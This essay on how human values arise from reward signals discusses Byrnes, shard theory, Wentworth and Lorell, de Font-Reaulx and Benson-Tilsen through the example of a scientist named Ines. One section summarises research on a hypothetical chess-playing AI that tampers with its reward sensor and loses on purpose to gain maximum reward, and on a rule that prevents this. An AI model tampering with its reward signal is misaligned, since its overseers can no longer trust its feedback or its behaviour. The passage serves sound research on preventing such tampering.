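Ines was alone when she found the mistake, so approval can explain her letter only if she can get it without an audience. Byrnes explains how with the example of a spider. Evolution could build a detector that triggers a negative signal when a large spider is in view, but not one for a spider hidden behind the sofa, because no particular sight or sound goes with that. If the brain relied on the detector alone, a person who saw the spider and then closed her eyes would receive no further negative signal, and she would gradually learn that unseen spiders are harmless. People don't learn this, so Byrnes infers that the brain generalises before it produces the signal. Merely believing that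 a spider is near would then trigger a real negative signal, which would maintain the fear.

Byrnes thinks approval works the same way. Someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment gets the reward then, just by thinking. Someone who imagines a friend learning of a good deed gets a fainter version of the reward that the friend's actual admiration would bring. Byrnes calls the result pride, and suspects that people think about how they look to others perhaps 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. He noticed himself doing this when he wondered why he always reread his own posts after someone important had praised them. He thinks he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

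Psychologists working independently of Byrnes have reached a similar view of pride. In Estrada's report for the University of California, Santa Barbara, Daniel Sznycer describes pride as "an internal reward" for acts that make other people value us. His co-author Leda Cosmides adds that people need to anticipate what will bring approval before they act, which requires some inner estimate of how others would react.

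It is less clear that imagined approval is enough to motivate Ines, who knows that no one will find out. Another reader objected that people feel guilty about doing wrong even when they are sure they will never be caught, and that this doesn't feel like imagining an audience. Byrnes answers that being sure does not switch off the reaction, just as a person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside would still be anxious even if she were certain it could not get out. But he grants that the effect may be very small, and he expects people to break norms more often when they are confident of getting away with it. Since Ines is giving up a grant, either imagined approval is a much stronger reward for her than Byrnes suggests, or she has another motive as well.

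The proposal's bigger weakness is that it is hard to test. Nobody has identified the neurons in question, and the figure of 10,000 is a guess. The current version of the underlying theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its subtitle. When a reader suggested experiments, such as testing whether people try harder to make amends when someone could find them out, Byrnes said that he could probably explain the results whichever way they came out. For the same reason, Ines's letter is not evidence for his view. A defender can attribute any honest act in private to an audience in the person's head.

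Byrnes's view implies that people would soon stop being honest if Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward stopped. He compares this to an activity you like that turns out to be completely miserable and embarrassing. You might try it once more, he says, but not ten times. But misery is a negative signal, not just an absence of reward, so Ines would presumably unlearn honesty more slowly if it merely stopped being rewarded than if it began to hurt. Losing her friends would not stop the reward signal as long as she could imagine what they would have thought of her.

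### Goals that define reward

The accounts so far begin with inborn rewards and try to reach honesty from there. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), begin with the goal. Standard learning models treat reward as something the world hands to the learner, like points in a video game. But the world provides only sights, tastes and sounds, and the brain has to work out what they are worth. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and less again to a committed vegetarian. Juechems and Summerfield propose that the brain compares the person's present state with a desired state, called a set point, and that reward is whatever reduces the distance between them:

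reward = old distance − new distance

The body regulates needs such as water around set points, and moving closer to a set point brings reward. If an animal is 5 units short of water and drinks 1, its distance from the set point falls from 5 to 4 and the reward is 1. Once it is fully hydrated, more water brings no reward. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form further set points as they learn, for things like financial stability, health and moral worth. The brain then has to combine its distances from several set points, which they describe with a general formula. The simplest familiar version is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls.

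Suppose the mistake leaves Ines 4 units short of the moral worth she aspires to, and she is already 3 units short of the professional standing she wants. Her combined distance from these two goals is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Reporting the mistake would remove the moral shortfall but damage her standing, so how rewarding it is depends on how much her standing falls.

| Standing lost by reporting | Moral shortfall afterwards | Standing shortfall afterwards | New distance | Reward |
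|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 |

In the model, honesty is rewarding because it brings a person closer to her set point, the state she aims for. The calculation doesn't include food or friends. The model also implies that someone who has reached her set point gets nothing further from honesty, but would experience a lie as a loss because it would take her away from that point.

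Some ordinary behaviour fits this picture. People work for months to climb a mountain or solve a puzzle when finishing seems to be the only reward. Taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when they could earn more by staying. A school student who wants to be a lawyer settles on law and then asks what will get her closer to it, such as studying tonight instead of going out, rather than comparing how rewarding every possible future would be.

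Juechems also looked for these distances in the brain. People in a scanner managed a virtual zoo, choosing between offers of lions and elephants, and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. A zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units, so keeping the numbers even earned more. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked how far a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. A neighbouring region tracked the size of the imbalance. This suggests that the brain can compute progress towards a balance between two goals. But, as Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge, the balance mattered to participants because it earned them money, so the experiment can't show that a goal produces reward by itself.

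In *Executive function assigns value to novel goal-congruent outcomes* (2022), Samuel McDougle and colleagues told people to aim for unfamiliar images, which had no worth of their own, and had them learn by trial and error which choices produced them. Participants learnt from the images as they would from rewards, and brain scans showed reward-like responses in dopamine circuits. Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins argued in 2023 that theories of learning should take into account that a person's current goals help determine which outcomes count as rewards.

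An instruction given minutes earlier can therefore change what the brain's reward circuits respond to, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only things like food and pain can trigger them. This finding is weaker evidence about what people value for its own sake. Rigoli points out that people may follow an experimenter's instructions to feel capable, avoid boredom or win the experimenter's approval. The image would then be a means to an inborn social reward, and participants would have no reason to want it after leaving the laboratory.

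### What sets the goals?

If things are rewarding because they bring progress towards goals, we seem to need something other than reward to explain why a person has those goals. Juechems and Summerfield raise this problem themselves. In standard models, people choose goals for the reward they expect from them, so the explanation is circular if reward is itself progress towards a goal. Saying that each goal serves a further goal avoids the circle, but then the further goal needs explaining too.

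The answer is easy for thirst, because the set point is inborn. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs could give rise to simple goals, which require more complex goals, and so on up to becoming a lawyer. This ends the regress, but it makes the later goals means to the earlier ones. Ines would want honesty for the sake of something else, ultimately food, safety or company. To explain how she could want honesty for its own sake, Juechems and Summerfield would need something like conditioned reinforcement to turn the means into an end, and that would bring in the problem of fading.

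They also mention friends and advertising, and admit that they do not know how people arrive at their goals. They think the process is partly arbitrary and closely tied to identity and the sense of self. A defender of the self-endorsed view could argue that if Ines aims at honesty because she thinks of herself as an honest scientist, then her belief about herself sets the standard by which her brain computes reward, so the belief is more fundamental than the reward. A defender of the reward-grounded view can ask why that picture of herself appeals to her, and Byrnes would answer that it appeals to her because people she admires would admire it. The set-point model is compatible with both views because it describes what a goal does once a person has it and doesn't explain where the goal came from.

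It makes a distinctive prediction about what happens if the inborn signals stop. Suppose that food, touch and approval no longer triggered reward signals in Ines's brain, but that her brain still compared her state with her set points. Moving closer to honesty would still produce reward, and her honesty could last as long as the set point did. If her brain also lost the ability to turn progress into a signal, she might still know what sort of person she had wanted to be but have no motivation to become that person.

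### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner offered another account, shard theory, in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Turner worked, describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that reward signals form and that become active in particular contexts. Suppose a man tells a joke and his friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward signal, and his brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to see his friend and the idea of telling the joke. Those thoughts then come more easily and carry more weight in similar situations. After many such occasions, he has a shard for friendship.

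Before the hug, six-year-old Ines had thought something like "I'd better tell him about the vase". Her brain strengthened that thought for situations in which she had done something wrong and someone she trusted was about to find out. The thought was about her father and the vase, so she need not have come to want reward itself. As she grew up, the same tendency could spread to teachers, friends and eventually readers of her papers, but it might not spread everywhere. A scientist who corrects her own published data may still tell her aunt that she loves a scarf she dislikes, and on this theory the two decisions need not come from a single principle of honesty.

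Shard theory differs here from the reward theory of Arpaly and Schroeder. If her father's approval triggered the signal, then on their theory young Ines wanted approval for its own sake, as Juan did, and owning up was a way to get it. Shard theory gives more weight to the thoughts that reward strengthened, so Ines could have learnt a motive to own up even though approval triggered the signal. This makes it easier to see how a crude signal could produce a value that the signal does not detect.

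The theory's weakness is that it is still mostly a framework. The friend's smile illustrates the theory but is not experimental evidence for it. *Shard Theory*, an overview written for AI researchers, presents the theory as a research programme that applies ideas from machine learning to both human values and artificial systems. To test it on honesty, a psychologist would need a record of which thoughts came just before a child's rewards over many years, and nobody has one. It is also unclear how strong or general a tendency must be to count as caring about honesty rather than a habit of owning up.

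Shard theory's implications for Ines's honesty after rewards stop depend on how her brain responds to their absence. If the brain changes a shard only when a reward signal arrives, her honesty would stay as it was on the day of the last signal. But in the standard model, when an expected reward fails to arrive, the brain lowers its estimate of that reward. If honesty works the same way, an honest act that doesn't bring the expected reward would weaken her tendency to be honest.

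## Is reward evidence about our values rather than what they consist of?

In most of the accounts of Ines's honesty, reward trains her by changing her tendencies, whatever she thinks of the signals. The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, argue that reward also informs her. On their view, a reward signal is not itself the value, but the brain treats it as evidence of what the person values, much as someone indoors treats a visitor's wet coat as evidence of rain.

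### Learning about one's own values

Wentworth and Lorell distinguish between learning and learning about something. A rat that presses a lever more often after getting food has learnt something, but it need not have any beliefs about levers that could be true or false. A geologist who changes her mind about the age of a rock is correcting a belief about the rock. Wentworth and Lorell think people learn about their own values in the geologist's way. People say, for example, that they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that an ambition they pursued for years was only a social script. They are admitting that they were wrong about their values, not just reporting that one urge has replaced another.

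Wentworth and Lorell use "values" to mean a structure inside the mind, which a person's statements, choices and moments of bliss indicate only imperfectly. It's puzzling how anyone could learn about this structure, because two people can agree on every fact about the outside world and still want different things. Those facts alone don't seem to show anyone what to want, a problem philosophers call the gap between "is" and "ought". Wentworth and Lorell also ask what reward is for, since it clearly affects people's values but isn't identical to them. Their answer to both puzzles is that reward is the evidence from which people learn about their values. This closes the gap only in a limited sense, because reward can show Ines what she does value but not whether she ought to value it.

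The everyday remarks are also weaker evidence than the essay suggests. "I used to care about politics and now I don't" describes a change in values rather than a mistake about them, and someone disappointed by a cruise may have learnt something about cruises but nothing about her own values. The remarks show that people have beliefs about their values, but not that reward corrects those beliefs.

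### Eating ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a plate of escamoles. Suppose Ines orders them without knowing what they are. Their good taste triggers reward signals, and she concludes that they are worth eating. Then the waiter tells her that they are ant larvae. She pictures them squirming and feels disgust, a negative signal that lowers her estimate of their value. Someone at the next table says that escamoles are very healthy. Ines already believes that health matters, so her estimate rises to the extent that she trusts the speaker, without any new reward signal.

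Later she reflects that people automatically recoil from putting insects in their mouths, so her disgust may come from this reflex and be weak evidence about her values. She partly restores her estimate, though the thought of the larvae may still bother her.

Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Lorell illustrates it with a wet pavement, which could be due to rain or to a sprinkler. Someone who learns that the sprinkler was on should become less confident that it rained, because the sprinkler is enough to account for the water.

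Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Before she feels any disgust, suppose Ines thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she truly disvalues escamoles, meaning that eating them goes against her values. If she does disvalue them, she has a 90 per cent chance of feeling disgust. If she doesn't, the chance is 10 per cent. Once she feels disgust, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she disvalues them:

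(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79 per cent

Now she learns that she has a reflex that would cause disgust 90 per cent of the time by itself. She would then escape disgust only if the reflex failed and nothing else caused it either. If she disvalues escamoles, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chance of disgust is 0.99. If she doesn't, the chance of escaping is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the chance of disgust is 0.91. The calculation becomes:

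(0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.91) = 0.297 / 0.934 ≈ 32 per cent

Ines's probability that she disvalues escamoles is almost back to 30 per cent, although she feels exactly as disgusted as before. Disgust used to be nine times as likely if she disvalued them as if she didn't. Now it is only about 1.09 times as likely, so it is almost no evidence. If the reflex caused disgust only half the time, her final probability would be about 43 per cent.

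Byrnes would say that Ines decides to dismiss her disgust before she does the reasoning about causes that seems to justify the decision. In his view, the thought of oneself wanting or avoiding something is itself pleasant or unpleasant. If Ines likes to think of herself as an adventurous eater, the thought of being squeamish is unpleasant, and this may be why she dismisses her disgust as a mere reflex.

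An experiment could help distinguish between the two explanations. Psychologists could serve people an unfamiliar food that makes them slightly queasy, and tell half of them that a harmless additive causes this in nearly everyone. If people treat reward as evidence, those told about the additive should rate the food higher than equally queasy people who weren't. That result would be hard to reconcile with Byrnes's explanation, because hardly anyone's self-image depends on a food additive.

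### Values as a pattern in the rewards

If Ines has beliefs about her values, those beliefs should be about something. Wentworth and Lorell's answer, in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), begins with a computer-generated video of a strange object they call a squirgle. The squirgle exists only in the video, but a viewer can recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and notice a scratch she had missed. Readers can likewise make discoveries about Harry Potter, although he never lived. Wentworth and Lorell think values are fictional in this sense. People see their values only through reward signals, as viewers see the squirgle only on the screen, and the signals do not depict some further object in the world.

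The squirgle counts as a thing because it makes the video easier to compress. Describing one object and its movements conveys the same content much more briefly than listing every dot on the screen. Similarly, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of valuations briefly describes many of her reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is an empirical claim. If human reward signals had no such pattern, a sceptic who said people have no values would be right.

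The same criterion separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Suppose Tom visits his sister's baby once a week for 32 weeks, and each visit brings either a positive or a negative signal. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so listing every signal takes 32 bits. A shorter description might give the sign at the start, which takes 1 bit, and then identify each week when something different happened, which takes 5 bits per week because five yes-or-no questions can identify one week out of 32.

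| Tom's signals | One valuation with exceptions | A valuation that switches |
|---|---|---|
| Negative for 16 weeks, then positive for 16 | 1 + 16 × 5 = 81 bits | 1 + 5 = 6 bits |
| Positive every week except week 20 | 1 + 5 = 6 bits | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 bits |

In the first row, the shortest description contains a switch, so Tom's values changed, perhaps because he had a child of his own. Wentworth and Lorell give parenthood and ageing as typical causes of such changes. In the second row, treating week 20 as an exception, perhaps because Tom had flu, takes fewer bits than describing a change in his values and a change back a week later.

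Now suppose Tom's signals were positive in all 32 weeks, but until week 16 he told everyone babies bored him. One bit describes the whole record without a switch, so only his belief changed. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who thinks he values power regardless of the harm to others, then finds he is squeamish about trampling on them. If he would always have felt this way, he has discovered something about his values.

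Real reward signals vary in strength, and nobody has a complete record of the ones a person receives. The result also depends on which ideas the describer can express briefly. If "when Tom is well" counts as a short phrase, the second record might show that Tom values visiting the baby when he is well, and week 20 would no longer be an exception.

### A hidden quantity

De Font-Reaulx, who presented his view in May 2026 at *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* at UMass Amherst, reached a similar position by starting from a different puzzle. In standard learning models, the learner both learns from reward and tries to obtain it, but it is hard to find anything in people that fills both roles. People can learn from inborn signals, but if they also aim to obtain those signals, the old complaint against hedonism applies. If they aim to achieve goals instead, Juechems and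 Summerfield's problem of where goals come from returns.

De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes that the mind learns from reward signals but aims at a different quantity, which he calls basic value and which it cannot observe directly. He compares this to vision. Light from a cup produces a signal in the eye, and the brain uses it to represent how far away the cup is. The representation is about the cup's distance, not the signal in the eye. In the same way, a reward signal changes the brain's estimate of how good cheese is, but the estimate is not about the signal. He calls this view evidentialism about reward.

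The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2023) discusses the related view that pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent things as good or bad. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, discusses the view that desiring something is rather like perceiving it as valuable. In neuroscience, Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, treats liking as early information about how good something will be in the long run, which later information can cancel.

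De Font-Reaulx also states his view mathematically. A parameter θ, hidden from the learner, fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a. After each step, the learner receives an observation, o, which is the reward signal. One kind of learner assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ and revises them by Bayes' rule, as Ines did with the escamoles. A simpler learner uses the temporal-difference algorithm with o in place of the reward, r.

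With a separate estimate for each situation and a suitable learning rate, the simpler learner's estimates will approach the correct ones if the signal is unbiased. This means that for every kind of step, the average signal equals the basic value:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

A noisy signal can meet this condition because random errors cancel out over time, but a systematically misleading signal can't. De Font-Reaulx's example is someone whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar. Suppose the numbers are as follows, and nothing of value comes after the meal.

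| Food | Basic value | Reward signal | Where the estimate ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentils | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Doughnut | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for the doughnut starts at 0 and rises to 0.45, then 0.675, then about 0.79. The first doughnut takes the estimate past the correct figure, and each further doughnut increases the error. Basic value and the signal both average 0.5 across the two foods, so a signal can match basic value on average across a diet even when it is wrong for every food in it. The condition therefore has to hold for each kind of step separately.

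People can also correct an estimate by reasoning. De Font-Reaulx imagines wanting a doughnut, reading that it contains 600 calories, and wanting it less before taking a bite. This resembles Ines hearing that escamoles are healthy.

### Faking the evidence

Computer scientists had already worked out a formal version of the idea for artificial agents. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess program that uses a referee's scores to learn which positions are worth reaching. An ordinary reward-seeking program clever enough to tamper with its own sensor would make the sensor report the maximum score. Everitt and Hutter hoped that treating scores as evidence would remove the program's reason to do this, but found that it was not enough.

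In their example, the program assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth −1 and a one-third probability to it being worth 1. It can play on to a neutral position, which is worth 0 either way, or it can lose and make its sensor report 1. The program treats the report as accurate, and an accurate report of 1 after a loss would rule out losing being worth −1. It therefore predicts that after losing and tampering it will be certain that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1 and loses on purpose. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions, such a program ranks its options exactly as a reward-seeking program does.

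Their remedy is to forbid any action if the scores the program expects to see afterwards differ from those its present beliefs about the goal predict. The program can still learn from surprises, but it can't plan to steer its own beliefs. It must judge losing by its present beliefs, which give an expected score of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. This is worse than 0, so it plays on. Everitt and Hutter compare learning about the goal to looking in the fridge for milk, and manipulating the evidence to holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

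This result matters for people because both versions of the evidence view are meant to explain why people resist wireheading. Wentworth and Lorell say that people can avoid it because they have beliefs about their values, and de Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent would not deliberately mislead itself about its own aim. The chess program shows that both explanations must also assume that a person knows how reward signals go wrong and allows for this when she plans. Ines has some of this knowledge, because she knows about the reflex. Everitt and Hutter considered giving their program a full account of how its signals could go wrong, but feared that this would be too hard to specify. They assumed instead that signals are accurate unless the program tampers with them. This assumption would be false of people, whose signals can mislead them without any tampering, as when they like sugar.

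### Does this equate values with reward after all?

A reader of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* objected by citing rats that seek salt only when they are short of it, and so seem to value a steady balance all along. The reply was that the rats do value a steady balance if that is the shorter description of their rewards, and that on this view a value is never a single signal.

But a pattern in reward signals is made of those signals, even though they are also evidence about it. The first notes of a song are evidence of the melody for someone who hasn't heard the rest, and the melody consists of the notes in their order. Values as Wentworth and Lorell describe them are related to reward signals in much the same way. When another reader asked whether values could outlast the loss of every reward signal, the reply was that values normally "ground out in the reward stream", even if people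 could restore the stream from stored estimates.

This makes Wentworth and Lorell's theory a form of the reward-grounded view, though one that leaves a lot of room for error. Ines may be wrong about her values for years, but a belief about them can't be true if it conflicts with the whole pattern of her reward signals. If neither honest acts nor the thought of them had ever brought her a positive signal, her belief that she valued honesty would be false, however sincere she was.

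De Font-Reaulx avoids this result because basic value is not made of reward signals, though it is less clear what it is made of. He defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that increases motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does by how holy he takes things to be, even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes such estimates accurate as a further question, so he does not have to say that value exists independently of people. But his convergence result is that estimates will approach the right answer, and for Kurt there may be no right answer.

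De Font-Reaulx's view also raises the question of whether people can care about things for their own sake. He holds that nothing has terminal or instrumental value outright, because every motive tracks expected basic value. A critic could say that this turns honesty into a means to basic value, which is the complaint de Font-Reaulx makes about theories based on inborn signals. He could answer that to see honesty as good is already to care about it, with no further goal involved. That answer is reasonable, but it makes basic value less like something Ines pursues and more like the degree to which she cares. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that neither the brain's estimates of expected value nor its representations of reward fully account for a person's values.

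### Is there anything for beliefs to converge on?

Byrnes agrees that desires shift as people learn and think, but he doubts that they converge on anything that deserves to be called "our values". Learning about something implies that there is a fact about it and that the learner's beliefs tend to get closer to that fact. Wentworth and Lorell first answered that the brain may treat values as a fact whether or not there is one. They compared it to a program that is built to believe it lives in a simple simulated world but is really connected to a webcam. The program will form beliefs about objects that don't exist. The compression criterion was their attempt to say when beliefs about values, unlike the program's beliefs, are about something real.

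A person's rewards might contain several patterns instead of one. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that people learn values through more than one brain system, and that if these systems use different reward functions, there is no single function to discover. Wentworth and Lorell can accept this, since they don't think human values are one uniform thing. This is harder for De Font-Reaulx to accept, because he holds that basic value is the single target of every motive and never changes.

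The two theories describe some ordinary lives quite differently:

| Case | Wentworth and Lorell | De Font-Reaulx |
|---|---|---|
| A woman has a child and starts to enjoy the company of babies | Her values changed, if a description with a switch is shorter | Her estimates changed, and basic value did not |
| One twin grows up among people who praise hard work, the other among people who praise clever puzzles, and each comes to love what those around them praised | They have different values, both equally real | If basic value is the same for both, the signals misled at least one of them |
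| A man is embarrassed by the cause he lived for as a teenager | It depends on whether the cause was rewarding at the time | He was wrong about its basic value then, or he is wrong now |

De Font-Reaulx could soften these verdicts, because in his model basic value depends on the situation. Babies could have a high basic value for a parent and a low one for everyone else, and each twin's upbringing could count as part of that twin's situation. But if every difference in upbringing counts as a difference in situation, then no upbringing can mislead anyone, and a changing target would explain everything that an unchanging one does.

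One reader of the earlier essay thought it wrong to describe the teenager as mistaken, because the teenager's values were developing, like wine maturing in a barrel, rather than being discovered. Wentworth and Lorell can agree in some cases, because their theory allows values to change. But if values keep changing as a person ages, the person's beliefs about them may never settle.

### What makes a signal misleading?

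We need a reason to think someone values health before we can say that sugar misleads her about healthy eating. Her basic value might be healthy eating, in which case her reward signal wrongly responds to sugar, or it might be sweetness, in which case the signal is accurate. Both hypotheses predict exactly the same signals, so if she starts out thinking they are equally likely, Bayes' rule will keep them equally likely no matter how many doughnuts she eats.

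The comparison with vision fails here, because someone who suspects an optical illusion can walk over to the cup and measure the distance. De Font-Reaulx says that people can discount a manufactured reward once they know its source, as they would an illusion, but knowing the source helps only if they have another way of finding out what is valuable. Learning about the 600 calories puts someone off a doughnut because she already cares about her weight or health. If reward is the only evidence about value, that concern must rest on earlier reward signals or on assumptions her brain started with, and those could also be misleading.

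In reply to a reader who asked about the "author" of human values, Wentworth and Lorell said that a person's values are the ones her reward stream contains, even where these differ from whatever evolution might have "intended". They therefore don't judge whether sweetness misleads us by the purpose for which the taste evolved, which was to guide our ancestors to nourishing food.

They rely instead on known causes of interference. A viewer who knows how televisions break will conclude, when half the screen turns blue, that the set is faulty, not that half the squirgle has become a blue square. They would likewise treat a drug rush as interference with the reward signal. But a reader of the earlier essay pointed out that the facts often fit both interference and a real feature of someone's values. Someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when she is ill could say that illness distorts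 her rewards, or that she values singing only when she is healthy, and further evidence would not settle which is right.

Wentworth and Lorell accept this and compare values to the temperature of a gas. If we treat temperature as a hidden quantity that explains the speeds of the particles, someone who knew every speed would still be slightly unsure of the temperature. Similarly, two people with similar rewards could disagree about their values because their brains start from different assumptions. The comparison shows that a hidden quantity can be useful even when the evidence doesn't fully determine it. But the speeds leave only a tiny range of possible temperatures, whereas a different assumption about which signals to trust can reverse the conclusion about whether someone values a whole activity.

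The escamoles example raises the same difficulty for the compression criterion. Recoiling from insects is one of the most regular features of Ines's reward stream, so any short description of the stream would include the reflex. By that criterion, the aversion looks like one of her values, yet when we explain it away, we treat it as interference. Being inborn can't disqualify it, because much of her pleasure in the taste was presumably inborn too. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that the shortest description has two parts, a set of values and a reflex, just as a description of a video might consist of an object and a faulty screen. But the length of the description doesn't determine which part to call her values.

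In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, the diner settles this by thinking it over and finding that he doesn't endorse his disgust. That judgment might itself rest on earlier rewards, perhaps for being open-minded about food, but we would still need to know why those rewards should override his disgust. If they should because he approves of them, then his beliefs about his values help determine what those values are.

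## Can believing that you value something make you value it?

A diner who thinks of himself as an adventurous eater may dismiss his disgust at ant larvae and order them again. If he was adventurous all along, his belief only describes a value he already had. For the self-endorsed view to hold, his belief must help create or sustain a value he would otherwise lack.

### Reading a purpose into the past

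In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes how believing that you value something could make you value it. He suggests that people look back over what they have done, ask what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve by it, and adopt the answer as their own goal. He calls this the FIAT hypothesis, short for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos" (a telos is a purpose).

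Suppose Karim moves to a town with a river. He likes watching water, so he walks along the bank on Sundays. Litter disgusts him, so he sometimes picks it up. He signs a neighbour's petition against a factory's waste pipe because refusing would be awkward. These acts have separate causes and no common aim. Looking back over the year, Karim thinks that someone who did all this on purpose would be trying to protect the river. He concludes that the river matters to him, so he learns to test the water and misses a football match for a clean-up. These new acts give him more behaviour to interpret, and they fit his belief better than the old ones did because his belief had prompted them. A few years later he may decide that he cares about wild places in general.

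Benson-Tilsen thinks this process could explain how people come to have abstract goals. Evolution could give a baby an aversion to pain, but it could not write a concept such as "avoid death" into the genes. A child who notices that she avoids pain, illness, getting lost and being helpless might conclude that she is avoiding whatever they have in common, and death resembles an extreme version of each. People can also infer values from other people's behaviour. A toddler whose mother stops her from touching a glass sculpture learns that it is precious, and may start to treat it that way herself.

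One gap Benson-Tilsen acknowledges in his hypothesis is that "interpretation needs a criterion", a phrase he quotes from a colleague. Karim could also interpret his year as showing that he likes fresh air, or that he can't say no to his neighbours, and the hypothesis doesn't predict which interpretation he will settle on. Benson-Tilsen raises the same problem about snakes. Infants pay special attention to snakes without clearly fearing them, and they might later interpret this attention as a sign that snakes are dangerous. But they could just as well conclude that snakes are good to eat. They also pay special attention to human faces, so attention alone doesn't indicate danger.

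The other gap is that rival explanations predict much the same behaviour. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawns. Only 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign with a similar message. Accepting the tiny sign may have led them to conclude that they cared about road safety. They may instead have wanted to look consistent, or have got into the habit of saying yes. Benson-Tilsen adds that good deeds sometimes have the opposite effect, because people feel that they have earned the right to behave badly.

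He does suggest a test to distinguish his hypothesis from a wish to impress others. If Karim has really adopted the goal, he should pick up litter even when he is alone on the path, whereas someone who only wants to look public-spirited has less reason to. However, Byrnes's idea that people find imagined approval rewarding also predicts that Karim would pick up litter when alone, so the test can't show that his belief works without reward.

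A reader of the essay looked for evidence against its hypothesis in people who did something that surprised even themselves, that they had never seen anyone else do, and that served a goal they plausibly had all along. One example was Christopher Thomas Knight, who walked into the Maine woods as a young man and lived there alone for 27 years. If Knight wanted solitude before he had done anything to suggest it, he did not get that value by interpreting his past. The hypothesis could still be true, since it concerns many human values but not all of them.

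Benson-Tilsen also asks how a fictitious goal differs from a real one that the person hasn't yet recognised. If Karim cared about the river from his first walk, he has discovered a value he already had. Wentworth and Lorell's compression criterion offers one way to tell the two apart. If "he likes water, hates litter and avoids awkwardness" describes his early reward signals more briefly than "he wants to protect the river" does, then the goal was fictitious when he first attributed it to himself. It could still become real later if acting on it changed what he found rewarding.

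### Bem's outside observer

Benson-Tilsen notes that his hypothesis resembles self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967. According to Bem, people partly learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, by watching what they do and considering the circumstances. A man asked whether he likes brown bread may think, "I must do, I'm always eating it." Bem thought people rely on such evidence when their inner feelings are weak or unclear.

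Bem's theory explains how Karim comes to believe that he cares about the river. Benson-Tilsen adds that Karim then uses this belief to decide what to do, including whether to do things he has never done before. Bem could be right about how the belief forms even if it didn't affect what Karim does.

In *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole treat beliefs about one's own values as assets that a person can invest in. Their model assumes that people sometimes have a clear sense of how much they care about something but may later forget it, whereas they remember what they did. They therefore have a reason to act in ways that will later give them welcome evidence about their values.

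Suppose Karim will later judge whether he cares deeply about the river from what he remembers doing, and will start out thinking it equally likely that he does or doesn't. Suppose also that a man who cares has a 90 per cent chance of turning out for a clean-up in the rain, and a man who doesn't has a 30 per cent chance. If Karim remembers turning out, the probability that he cares is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75 per cent. If he remembers staying in bed, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 12.5 per cent. Someone who likes to think of himself as caring therefore has an extra reason to go. But if men who don't care also go 90 per cent of the time, to feel better about themselves, Karim's estimate stays at 50 per cent when he remembers going.

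This model supports the self-endorsed view less than it may seem to. In the model, how much Karim really cares stays the same however many clean-ups he attends. He changes only his belief about how much he cares, and he does so because he finds the belief pleasant or useful. A defender of the reward-grounded view could accept all of this.

### Do people come to like what they choose?

Psychologists have studied whether choices change preferences since Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment. Brehm asked 225 women students to rate eight household appliances, let most of them choose one of two to take home, and then asked them to rate all eight again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen appliance and fell for the rejected one, particularly when the two had first been rated similarly. Students who received an appliance as a gift showed no such change. Psychologists call this widening gap in ratings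 the spreading of alternatives. Many explained it by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, such as "I turned down the toaster" and "I liked the toaster".

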